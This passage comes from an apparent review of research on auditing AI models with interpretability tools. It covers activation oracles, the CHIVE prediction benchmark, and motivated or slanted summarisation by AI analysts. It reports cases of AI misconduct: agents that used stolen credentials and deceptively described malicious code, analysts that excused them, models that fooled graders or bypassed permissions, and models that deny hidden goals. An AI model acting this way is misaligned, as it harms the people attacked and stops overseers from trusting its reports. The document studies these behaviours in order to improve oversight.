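The researchers also asked the oracle about topics that Chinese models censor. On Falun Gong and Tiananmen, it sometimes revealed more without activations than with real ones. Its own training had apparently loosened the censorship, so an auditor would have been wrong to attribute the answers to the target. However, the same oracle detected a faint push towards talking like a pirate before a language model could detect any change in the target's text. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* recommends that every evaluation of an oracle include a run without activations.

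Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, dispute some of these results. When asked whether a model's answer was sycophantic, an oracle was right only half the time because it tended to answer "no" to everything. But it usually leaned more towards "yes" in the sycophantic cases. Its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen sycophantic case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-sycophantic one, was 0.83, where guessing would give 0.5. This doesn't fully answer the earlier criticism, since the original post had already reported an AUROC of only 0.60 on its own 20 prompts.

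Bauer and colleagues also found that an oracle explained backtracking better than a text-only model when it received activations from the last 50 tokens instead of one. They accept that in many settings an auditor could learn the same thing by reading the model's written reasoning.

### Predicting what would change the model's behaviour

Auditors usually want to know why a model did something. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether internal evidence helps answer such questions. Three of the four researchers work at Anthropic and helped develop its natural-language autoencoders, so they had no obvious reason to want the tools to fail.

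Researchers judged an explanation by whether it helps someone predict what the model would do if the prompt were different. For example, Gemma-3-27B was explaining code that contained a function called randomNum(max, min), and it said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. If the parameter names misled the model, renaming them should prevent the mistake. The model made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses with the original names and in 1 of 30 with the names "a" and "b".

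The researchers built an automated pipeline, CHIVE, to produce thousands of cases like this:

1. The target model answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses to a prompt, and writes a yes-or-no question that defines it.
3. An agent based on the same model edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways to find the cause. The target answers each edited prompt 30 times, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 applies the fixed question to every response.
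4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the researchers discard weak investigations.

The researchers relied only on the measured effects of the edits, because many of the explanations were probably wrong in part. A claim that an edit would change the behaviour counted as true if the edit had moved the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it had moved the rate by 15 or less. The false claims were plausible, because the investigating agent had thought each one worth testing. After removing vague, confounded and unrepeatable cases, the researchers had 1,294 claims about Gemma.

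Another agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, then received a transcript and a claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It could make up to five calls to one of three tools. In each call to an activation oracle, the agent asked a question about a stretch of the transcript. Each call to a natural-language autoencoder returned descriptions of up to 32 activations. Each call to a sparse autoencoder returned the labels of the 15 most active components at up to 32 tokens. The agent could not alter the prompt or the activations, because that would have meant running the experiment whose result it had to predict.

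None of the tools beat the transcript-only baseline. The table gives the AUROC for Opus and for two other models the researchers tried in its place.

| Evidence | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

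The researchers tried to overturn this result by using a second target model, allowing up to ten calls, returning more tokens per call, and having Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool. On short transcripts, they also gave the agent a description of every token so that it could not miss the right one. None of these changes helped. Perhaps nobody could do much better than 0.81 without running the edits, but that would not explain why Gemini did so much worse with two of the tools.

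### Two facts without the link between them

The readouts almost always described both the feature of the prompt that the claim concerned and the behaviour, but they hardly ever connected the two. A language model acting as judge found only three of 479 true claims for which any description from the natural-language autoencoder stated that the feature caused the behaviour. When the judge read the descriptions of every token, not just those the agent had picked, the share rose only from 0.6% to 1.2%.

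Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they mostly repeated what the transcript already showed. Adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised the AUROC by 0.001.

The natural-language autoencoder changed the agent's verdict on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, usually towards "this edit would have no effect". As a result, the agent's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones. The verdicts depended on the internal evidence, but the evidence did not make them more accurate overall.

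Cases from earlier runs show how this happened. In one, Gemma wrongly explained a fragment of decompiled code as a trick to stop compiler optimisations. The agent first thought the surrounding code had caused the mistake. But the readouts were only about optimisation at every token of the explanation, so the agent correctly concluded that Gemma had memorised the association.

In another case, a user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, a video platform, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from a default setting in an unrelated tool. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the readouts described Gemma as listing famous streamers. From the transcript alone, the agent had leaned slightly towards the right cause. After seeing the readouts, it concluded that changing the default would make no difference. An auditor would have found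 the readouts in its report convincing.

The same tools had helped in auditing games, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest a reason. A flaw added by fine-tuning often appears in the readouts as a concept that is nowhere in the prompt, such as the secret word in Taboo, so an auditor can find it by looking for what doesn't belong. When an ordinary behaviour has an ordinary cause, the cause is already in the prompt, and seeing it in a readout adds little. The activations may not contain the link between cause and behaviour, or current tools may fail to detect it. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities.

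### What this means for system cards

Anthropic uses these tools in its *system cards*, its reports on new models' abilities and safety. In a blog post about the study, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) give several reasons why the tools might do better there. Most of CHIVE's behaviours are simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a short story. System cards discuss more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, which the model may represent more distinctly. Investigators can also concentrate on cases where a tool's output is unusually specific or surprising, which may be more informative than average.

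Another difference is that system cards often make claims about what a model believed, not about what would have changed its behaviour. One example is the claim that "the model viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". This reassures a reader only because it implies that the model would not have bypassed the permissions if it had thought this was wrong. That is a causal claim, and the tools provided no measurable help with such claims. Also, a readout taken after the act may show that the model recognises a past deception, which is different from having intended it.

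The post also points out that most case studies in system cards don't report what someone could have concluded from the transcript alone, so nobody can tell how much the tools added. It recommends marking which information came only from the tools. Where possible, investigators should test a causal claim by changing the prompt or the activations. The researchers advise treating causal claims based on the tools as only "suggestive evidence" until the tools improve on a test like CHIVE.

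This advice seems right, even though the test is only a proxy. Someone who can run an edited prompt doesn't need a readout to predict the result, so the tools matter most where no clean edit exists. But in those cases, nobody would notice if the tools were misleading.

### Models that predict their own behaviour

The same experiments can serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues showed Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B their own transcripts and trained them to answer yes or no to claims about what an edit would change. Both models improved substantially, including on transcripts from Petri, which were not in their training data. They came within 0.03 AUROC of Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts.

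The training also generalized to hints, such as a user's opinion about who was in the wrong in a personal dispute. Before training, Qwen3-8B always said that removing the opinion would change its answer. Afterwards, it said so in 82% of cases where the opinion had changed its answer and 9% of cases where it had not. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* has since used CHIVE in the same way to make training data for Qwen3.6-27B.

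These improvements don't show that the models were introspecting. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about themselves and on claims about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as that model predicted its own. An earlier study with the same two models found an advantage for self-prediction in a narrower test that used hints. The researchers can't explain the difference.

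Training the models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. The researchers gave these explanations to other models and asked them to predict the effects of edits. Weak models predicted better with the explanations than with the transcript alone, but strong models predicted worse, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong.

### Evidence from the wrong case

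CHIVE measured predictions, but an auditor usually reads a report. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) examined how a language model uses internal evidence when it writes a report. The assistant, Qwen2.5-7B, had to identify the duties, rights and exceptions in a passage from a law or policy on AI. The internal evidence came from a second small model, Gemma 2 2B, as it read the same passage.

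The assistant wrote 600 reports, one for each combination of 60 passages and ten evidence conditions. Some conditions supplied the passage alone or the output of a single interpretability tool. The most revealing condition gave the assistant internal evidence from a different passage without telling it. Five human reviewers wrote reference answers before seeing any reports, then scored the reports from four conditions on a scale of 1 to 5.

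| Evidence supplied with the passage | Correctness | Ties to the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts from the text | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal evidence from another passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

The assistant cited about ten pieces of evidence per report whether the internal evidence was right or wrong. It cited 93% of the available sparse-autoencoder labels when they belonged to the passage and 96% when they didn't. For a passage about confidentiality and complaints, one report got the confidentiality duty right but cited evidence about transparency that came from somewhere else.

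Of the 60 reports with shuffled evidence, 39 scored at least 4 for correctness, and only three of those warned that their evidence was weak. A reviewer who checked the conclusions against the law would have approved most of these reports and had no reason to suspect the citations. The misuse score is less informative, because any internal evidence cited in this condition was bound to be irrelevant.

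The wrong evidence lowered correctness by about a point. Broad labels such as "transparency" or "risk" sometimes led the assistant towards issues that weren't in the passage. The evidence therefore did influence the assistant, but mostly for the worse.

Both models are small by current standards, and the task is an odd one for internal evidence, because what a law requires doesn't depend on what Gemma computes while reading it. The assistant could always use the passage instead. An assistant auditing a model for hidden motives often has no such text, so shuffled evidence might do more harm there, or might be easier to notice. The reports that combined both kinds of evidence were the most useful on average, but they also drew on about seven times as many items as reports with text extracts alone, so Yoo does not attribute the gain to the combination itself.

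A stronger assistant, given a more suitable task, did rely on its evidence. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, had Claude Opus 4.1 run experiments to work out what individual components of GPT-2 do when it completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Researchers had already published the answer, and Claude could recite it from memory, down to the numbers of the components. It never mentioned this while it was working. To see whether it was using the experiments at all, the researchers replaced each result with

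$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{original result}+\alpha\cdot\text{scrambled result}$$

and gradually raised $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. Claude's explanations hardly changed at moderate levels of noise, but became much less accurate once $\alpha$ passed 0.7. Memory alone therefore can't account for its success. The results at lower levels are ambiguous, because Claude may have been relying on memory or may have seen the pattern through the noise. If the researchers had only compared its explanations with the published answer, they would not have known that it had any other source.

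### Evidence as a source of hypotheses

A common reply is that internal evidence only has to suggest an explanation, which an auditor then tests by other means. The readouts suggested such an explanation when Claude Opus 4.6 answered English questions in Russian.

Karvonen and colleagues tested this reply on four case studies from the work on natural-language autoencoders. They described each behaviour without its cause to Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, both trained before that work appeared, and asked each model ten times for its five best explanations. In every case, both models included the published cause among their first three guesses in at least six of the ten attempts. For the Russian replies, Opus 4.1 put faulty training data first in nine attempts and Opus 4.5 did so in three. For 491 and 492, both models put the right mechanism first every time.

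This weakens the claim that the readouts were needed to suggest these causes, but there were only four cases, and the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the answers. A correct guess can also miss what an auditor most wants to know, such as whether the model in the 491 case planned to deceive the user. When the hypothesis is evaluation awareness or an interest in rewards, auditors have it before they look at any readouts, so the tools can only corroborate it.

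The reply is stronger when nobody has yet noticed the behaviour that needs explaining. Karvonen and colleagues accept that the tools can help scan many transcripts for something unusual, or find a flaw that researchers trained into a model, as in the auditing games. But suggestions can also narrow a search, as the Petri summaries did in AuditBench.

A suggestion is also worth more when the alternatives are harder to test. Karvonen and colleagues expect that a frontier model could nearly always produce a roughly correct explanation within 10 to 100 guesses. A CHIVE investigation tests ten or more prompt edits for about $2, not counting the cost of running the target model, so an auditor could test a hundred guesses of that kind for around $20. A guess about a model's training data or a hidden motive can take far longer to check, so a readout that moved the right guess up the list would be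 more valuable.

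## Motivated summarisation: slanted accounts, with and without intent

An assistant that misreads its evidence can make a target model look better or worse than it is. In *motivated summarisation*, the errors tend to favour the same conclusion. The assistant might soften damaging findings but not reassuring ones, or overstate whatever supports the auditor's theory. Each error could look like an ordinary mistake, so an auditor can detect the slant only by comparing many of them.

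This definition applies whether or not the slant is intended. A model's habit of telling people what they want to hear is usually called *sycophancy*. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) point out that the word traditionally means calculated insincerity for personal gain, which assumes a human motive. They also find that sycophancy in models is hard to distinguish from related behaviour.

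Counting the errors on each side isn't enough to establish a slant. Suppose the readouts contain 40 damaging findings and 10 reassuring ones, and a careless assistant loses a fifth of them at random. It will drop about eight damaging findings and two reassuring ones, so 80% of its omissions flatter the target even though it treats both kinds alike. A fairer measure compares rates:

$$\text{slant} = \frac{\text{damaging findings lost}}{\text{damaging findings available}} - \frac{\text{reassuring findings lost}}{\text{reassuring findings available}}$$

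The careless assistant scores about 0 on average. An assistant that lost eight damaging findings and no reassuring ones would score 0.2. But a careless assistant would keep all ten reassuring findings about 11% of the time, so a single report is weak evidence of a slant.

An assistant's account may be slanted for at least four reasons: training taught it to please its reader, it has adopted the viewpoint of the system it is studying, it favours models of its own kind, or it is deliberately deceiving the auditor. Any of these could produce the same sentence in a report, so telling them apart requires keeping the evidence fixed, changing one condition and checking whether the slant changes.

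| Source of the slant | What to change | Result that would point to this source |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasing the reader | The opinion that the auditor expresses | The slant follows the opinion |
| Adopting the target's viewpoint | Whether the assistant sees the target's own reasons for acting | The slant shrinks when the reasons are missing |
| Favouring its own kind | Which model the assistant believes it is auditing | The assistant is milder about itself or its relatives |
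| Deliberate deception | Whether the assistant expects anyone to check | The assistant withholds findings that it can state when it expects a check |

None of these results would be conclusive. For example, an assistant that expects a check may simply work harder. Favouritism may also be narrower than it appears in the table. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models often rate an action more favourably when it appears to be their own, but that the effect is much weaker or absent for other models' actions.

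### Two kinds of reporter

In 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Xu described the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, or getting a model to report what it knows when people can't fully check its answers. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarises their distinction between a *direct translator*, which reports what the model internally represents, and a *human simulator*, which reports what a human judge would infer from limited evidence.

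A reporter that translates the target model's internal state and one that simulates the human judges give the same answer whenever the judges are right, so they are hard to tell apart in training. Suppose a developer trains a reporter on 1,000 questions about a target model, and human judges mark the answers. The judges are mistaken about 20 of the questions. A perfect translator loses marks on those 20, while a perfect simulator repeats the judges' mistakes and gets full marks. Training therefore slightly favours the simulator, and the developer can't see this from the score, which is excellent.

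The difference matters when the target has done something that a person wouldn't guess. In the case of 491 and 492, a reader of the transcript might well assume that the model planned to deceive the user. A human simulator would report that plan whether or not the activations contained any sign of it.

The incentive to simulate a human differs between parts of the chain. Reinforcement learning rewards a natural-language autoencoder for reconstruction, so it doesn't directly reward descriptions people find convincing. But the warm-up teaches the verbaliser to imitate Claude's guesses about what a model would be thinking, which are much like what a human simulator would write.

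An activation oracle learns from questions with fixed answers. Bauer and colleagues suspect that the activations often don't contain the answers to the questions in LatentQA, an earlier training set, so training on it may reward guessing. An oracle that has learned to guess will tend to give whatever answer the question makes likely. For their own training set, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a target model's written reasoning in two and write questions about the second part. The oracle then has to predict how the model's reasoning will continue, rather than recover details of the user's prompt.

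The assistant that writes the final report is probably the most exposed, because it is usually a general-purpose model trained partly on people's preferences. *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) describes how Sharma and colleagues traced some sycophancy to preference data that rewards agreement over correctness.

### When the auditor has a theory

An auditor who writes "I think this model is hiding something, see what the readouts show" has told the assistant which answer would be welcome. The closest experiments to this situation are in data analysis, where a model also has to draw a conclusion from ambiguous evidence.

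In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents survey data and asked them whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Each agent did the whole analysis 20 times under each prompt. The table shows in how many runs the agent concluded that the data supported the hypothesis.

| Prompt | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
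| The agent is a social scientist who believes the hypothesis | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| The agent should select the defensible results that best fit the hypothesis | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Claude Code's statistical estimates barely changed, even when its verdicts did. The change was in how it drew conclusions from those estimates. With the neutral prompt, half of its conclusions quoted a rule it had set in advance, such as requiring at least four of six results to be negative and statistically significant. When told to select supporting results, it quoted such a rule in only 2 of 20 conclusions. It seldom loosened a rule, and more often had none. An auditor who checked only the estimates would have missed the problem.

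The last prompt openly asks for selective reporting, so Claude Code's response to it is closer to obedience than to flattery. The stated belief is more like the case of an auditor with a theory, and it had no clear effect, although 20 runs could easily miss a small one. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) found that when prompts made a goal salient without stating a belief, models moved their estimates towards the implied preference and away from the true effect, which the researchers knew. A goal may influence a model more than a belief does, but the studies differ in other ways too.

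Balani and Panda separated a model's conclusions from its tone. They wrote four summaries of statistical results and four instructions, and collected 30 responses to each combination. Another language model compared every response with the correct interpretation. When the effect was real and they asked for brutal criticism, 97% of the responses wrongly cast doubt on the effect, compared with none under a neutral instruction. An auditor who demands harsh criticism to prevent flattery may therefore get a slant in the opposite direction.

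The model did not always err in the requested direction. When told to search for any sign of significance in a summary of a study too small to settle the question, it was wrong in all 30 responses, but mostly because it declared too confidently that there was no effect. On results with an obvious confound, it reached the right conclusion in all 120 responses, although demands for criticism made its tone harsher in 83% of cases. Each result depends on one fixed summary, so different data might give different figures.

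An assistant is sometimes right to change its answer to agree with an auditor. If an auditor who has studied a model for a week says that it is deliberately underperforming, the assistant has some reason to think so too. *BASIL* (2025) notes that tests which count changed answers can't separate such rational updates from sycophancy. In an audit, one way to separate them is to ask the assistant to report what the readouts contain separately from its conclusion, since the auditor's opinion may justify changing the conclusion but not the report of the readouts.

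The wording of a question can also affect the readouts, even when no preference is involved. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, the oracle's score rose from 2 of 16 with an open question to 11 of 16 when the question was whether the model would say "walk" or "drive". Naming the possible answers evidently helped, and an auditor can do this without favouring one theory by having the oracle score every candidate answer, as Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp did.

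### Selected evidence

An assistant can slant a report without saying anything false by choosing which readouts to include. Suppose a model that suspects a test mentions testing in 30% of its readouts, and an unsuspecting model does so in 10%. The auditor thinks the model suspects a test, and the assistant sends three readouts that mention testing. If the assistant had picked them at random, they would multiply the odds in favour of the auditor's theory by $3^3 = 27$.

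But if the assistant searched fifty independent readouts for such mentions, it would find at least three 89% of the time even if the model suspected nothing. Finding at least three should therefore multiply the odds that the model suspected something by only about 1.1. If the fifty readouts contained only three mentions, they would count against the theory that the model suspected something, because even an unsuspecting model would produce five on average.

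*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) argues that people given evidence chosen to fit their current hypothesis become more confident without getting closer to the truth. It tests this with 557 people who had to discover a hidden rule about number sequences with help from an AI. An ordinary language model suppressed discovery and inflated confidence about as much as one explicitly told to be sycophantic. An auditor should therefore ask how many readouts the assistant searched and how many of them counted against its account.

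### METR's AI analysts

The closest observed case of an assistant adopting the viewpoint of the system it studies comes from the August 2026 investigation by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, into the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The investigators used transcripts and messages as evidence, not activations.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes three investigators' six days of work at OpenAI. They had the 1,300 or so transcripts, as well as more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) compares the transcripts alone to about 10,000 novels.

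The AI agents that did most of the reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and often directed teams of other agents. About 5% of the agents under investigation ran on the same model. The AI analysts searched for particular kinds of behaviour, picked out passages for people to read and wrote up their conclusions, producing well over 1,000 pages.

The investigators had difficulty checking this work. Individual messages and snippets of reasoning made little sense without a lot of context, and the analysts' reports were often hard to understand and failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators had to defer substantially to the analysts.

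METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted an agent's view of events without question when reading its transcript. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository, with a description that made the code sound harmless. The analyst that wrote up the incident did not clearly state that this was malicious and deceptive, and METR considers its account substantially misleading.

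The investigators then asked another analyst to review the incident. It replied that the first account may have overstated the concern, because the agent had approval from "the board" and may have believed that the repository's owner had approved too. The board was an unauthorised message board where the agents involved in the attack talked to each other. Albergotti compares this reasoning to giving a bank robber the benefit of the doubt because the other robbers had approved the job.

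METR saw neither analyst lie outright, and had no specific evidence that either had deliberately understated the deception. A simpler explanation is that a transcript contains a lot about the agent's reasons and almost nothing from the people it harms, so an analyst that summarises the text in proportion will mostly repeat those reasons. The first analyst's account could also be an ordinary omission. The second analyst's reply is harder to explain as an omission, because the analyst treated other participants' approval as a justification.

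The wording of a request can encourage a slanted account. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) gave three language models access to the beliefs and forecasts of an agent that adjusted electricity generation to demand, and asked them to explain its decisions. When the agent moved generation in the wrong direction, the language models justified its decision in 80–95% of cases. The researchers treat these figures as upper bounds because each model saw only 20 cases and the prompt implied that the decision was right. Still, auditors often ask why a model did something, and that question makes it easy to answer with a justification.

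Readouts could make a summary more slanted. They describe what the target model represents, so they may contain its justification for an act but no one else's view of the act. If, according to a readout, the model saw a forbidden shortcut as legitimate, an assistant can easily drop "the model saw it as" and call the shortcut legitimate.

The suspected slant affects one of METR's own findings. Its searches found only rare and weak signs that the agents had reasoned about hiding their actions from people. GPT-5.6 Sol ran those searches, and METR acknowledges that it would have been hard to tell if the model had been misleading. Overly charitable analysts would tend to miss this kind of evidence. OpenAI researchers, who were separately monitoring for severe deception, said they had found nothing notable so far, which is some reassurance.

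The investigators also worried that the analysts exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. That slant would make the agents look more capable rather than more innocent, so it fits an analyst that accepts the agents' own descriptions of their work better than one that is trying to protect them. But the investigators can't cleanly separate these two explanations, because the analysts and some of the agents ran on the same model. Giving the same transcripts to another developer's model would have helped to distinguish them.

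### Deliberate deception

*Deceptive Automated Interpretability* (Lermen, Dziemian and Pérez-Campanero Antolín, 2025) showed that language models can mislead an overseer when they label another model's internal features. It is much harder to tell whether an assistant has done so in a real audit.

METR could not rule out that the analysis was deliberately slanted. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the incident and had cooperated with other agents in activity that it knew was unwanted. METR also thought that reading the transcripts might make collusion more salient to the analysts. The investigators noticed no specific lies in the analysis, but were not confident that they would have caught one.

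To show deception, an auditor needs evidence that the assistant recognised a finding and chose to misreport it. The assistant's written reasoning might not reveal this, but the auditor could also examine its activations. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested this on models with hidden goals that they had learned to deny. The researchers removed the model's written reasoning, added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and filled in the answer "Yes". An activation oracle then judged whether that answer was true. It separated lies about the hidden goal from honest answers on other subjects with an AUROC of 0.80 to 1.00, depending on the model.

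These results show that internal evidence can distinguish some lies from honest answers, but not that it can distinguish lies from mistakes, which is the distinction that matters for a slanted summary. The lies and the honest answers also concerned different subjects, so the oracle may have partly detected the subject. An auditor who uses an oracle to check the assistant also has to trust another language model's account, whereas a probe returns a score instead of an argument.

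### How much carelessness can explain

Most slanted summaries may simply be careless. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who did most of the transcript analysis, called the investigation a "slop-vestigation". He wrote that the analysts' work was often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details, and that the team had no strong reason to expect intentional sabotage.

Many of the errors did not obviously benefit anyone. One analyst overlooked a large amount of data while making a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Better prompts helped somewhat. METR believes that a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors. This suggests poor judgement, but we would also expect it if the analysts were slanting their work.

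Careless omissions can also look motivated. The evidence about the attack was mostly incriminating, so even random omissions would have made the agents look better. A blind spot can also make a tool err in one direction without any motive. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, for example, oracles had trouble naming the word their training had made familiar.

Given this evidence, carelessness and a borrowed viewpoint explain METR's experience well enough without deception. The absence of obvious lies is only weak support for that explanation, since a competent deceiver would make its errors look careless. The objection also works better for scattered mistakes than for a consistent tendency to excuse the agents. If that tendency came from how the model reads transcripts, it was unintentional but would still have affected one report after another.

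The distinction matters because random errors tend to cancel out and a shared slant does not. Suppose $n$ assistants rate the seriousness of an incident, and the auditor averages their ratings. If their random errors are independent, the expected squared error of the average is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

where $b$ is the slant they share and $\sigma$ is the typical size of their random errors. On a ten-point scale with a slant of 1 point and random errors of 2, a single rating will typically be off by about 2.2 points. With 25 assistants, the average will still be off by about 1.1, and no number of further assistants can bring that below 1. The auditor may also become more confident as the ratings converge.

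METR's second opinion on the stolen credentials had this weakness, and the second analyst's account was less accurate than the first's. A model from another developer might not have shared the slant. The investigators could also have asked for two accounts of the incident, one from the agent's point of view and one from Hugging Face's, and checked the transcript wherever they differed.

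## When the assistant is the model under audit

METR's AI analysts ran on the same model as some of the agents they were investigating. Such a close tie to the subject would disqualify a human investigator, but there is a serious argument for having a language model investigate itself, because it may be the best available means of interpreting its own activations.

The risks depend heavily on how closely the assistant is related to the target. The assistant can be the target itself, with identical weights, a copy of the target that researchers have retrained as a verbaliser, a *sibling* (another model from the same developer), or an *outside model* from a different developer. A model has an interest in the verdict if it affects something the model tends to protect, such as its own continued use.

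| Assistant | Knowledge shared with the target | Blind spots shared | Goals shared | Interest in the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target itself | All | All | All | Direct |
| A retrained copy | Most of what the target knew when researchers copied it | Most, plus any that retraining adds | All at the start, with an unknown share surviving retraining | None from its new training, but it may inherit one |
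| A sibling | Much, through similar data and methods | Many | Possibly some, if they come from shared training | Indirect |
| An outside model | Mostly public knowledge | Those common to language models | Unlikely to share an unusual one | None obvious |

One audit can involve several of these relationships. In Anthropic's auditing game, the verbaliser was a retrained copy of the target, while sibling models investigated and graded. A verbaliser can also fall between the categories. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues usually build verbalisers for Anthropic's largest models from an early snapshot of the target. These verbalisers seem to work on other versions of the same model too, though the researchers did not study this carefully. A verbaliser built from an early snapshot would lack any goal the target acquired later.

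### The case for self-reading

An activation has meaning only in relation to the weights that produce and use it, so the same numbers would mean something else, or nothing, in another model. A copy of the audited model has those weights and can already use the information in the activation. It should therefore need only a little training to put that information into words, whereas an outside model would have to learn the whole encoding from examples.

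Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* by training several models to describe the internals of Llama-3.1-8B. The models learned from labelled sparse-autoencoder components, then described whole activations, which they had not seen in training. Another model used each description to predict how strongly the activation would respond to different tokens. The scores in the table are the correlation between predicted and actual responses, multiplied by 100.

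| Source of the description | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, a copy of the target | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, its predecessor | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its chat version | 46.9 |
| The label of the most similar known component | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with a pre-trained translation layer | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with an untrained translation layer | 12.6 |

The copy easily beat a model almost nine times its size. It also learned faster. With less than 1% of the training data, it reached 89% of its final score, while Qwen reached 46% of its own, much lower final score.

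But the target's predecessor did just as well as the copy. Li, Guo and colleagues suggest that performance depends on how similar the two models' activations are. In support of this, the larger Llama's score nearly tripled when the researchers first trained a layer to translate the target's activations into the Llama's own. An auditor who distrusts the target may therefore be able to use a close relative instead and get almost the same reading, as long as the relative doesn't share the target's goal.

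The advantage of self-reading also varies with the task. Li, Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to predict what would happen to its answer if they removed a hint from a question. It was exactly right 83% of the time, compared with 58% for Llama-3.1-8B trained on the same task. Without this training, Qwen almost never predicted that removing the hint would change its answer. Karvonen and colleagues later tested a wider range of edits and found no advantage for self-reading.

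A model's ordinary explanations of its answers may also reflect some self-knowledge. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compared models' explanations of their own answers with explanations from models of other families that had given the same answers. Other models predicted the original model's behaviour better from its own explanation, even when the alternative came from a stronger model. Some of that advantage may come from a model's access to its written reasoning, but the advantage also appeared for Gemma 3 models, which write no reasoning before answering.

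### A verbaliser that shares the target's secret

In a striking example of self-reading in an audit, the verbaliser sometimes named the fictional Oxford paper when it read the flawed Claude Haiku 3.5. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had trained the verbaliser on generic text that never mentioned the paper, so they concluded that this training had drawn out knowledge already latent in the target. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same layer and similar text had components for individual quirks, but none for the idea of exploiting reward models.

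The verbaliser may have found the motive in the activation, or it may have found only an odd use of chocolate and supplied the rest from its own memory of the paper. Either would win the game, since the verbaliser is a copy of the target and has the same memories. In a real audit, auditors would need to tell these cases apart, because a model can know about a motive without acting on it.

A verbaliser that was only reciting from memory should have named the motive at any layer. The later-layer verbalisers did not mention it, which suggests that this one was reading the activation. A cleaner test would be to give this verbaliser activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 writing the same recipe. If it still named the motive, it would be reciting.

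Sharing a secret can also make a reader worse, as it did for the oracles trained on a Taboo player with the same secret word. That word was present throughout their training, whereas Anthropic's verbaliser trained on generic text that rarely concerned reward models. This may explain why the results differed, though the experiments also used different tools and models.

### Asking the model directly

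An auditor could skip the verbaliser and ask the target what it is thinking. But models learn from human writing how to talk about an inner life, whether or not they have any access to their own. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) addressed this by inserting a known concept into a model's activations, so that the model's report could be checked against it. Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations on text in capital letters, subtracted its activations on a control text, and added the difference to its activations in another conversation. In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that someone might inject a "thought" and asked whether it noticed one.

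Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought related to loudness or shouting before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the answer. At the best injection layer and strength, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did this about 20% of the time. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and warns that other details in the answers, such as the thought being "overly intense", may be invented.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected a "bread" vector into the activations before that word, the model accepted the word as its own. The model's account of its intentions therefore depended on its earlier internal state, but after the injection that account was wrong, because the model had never chosen the word.

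Later work on open models supports a narrower interpretation of these results. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that models can detect an injection without being able to identify it, and that the models often guess a common, concrete word such as "apple". A model could therefore correctly tell an auditor that something was injected but make up what it was.

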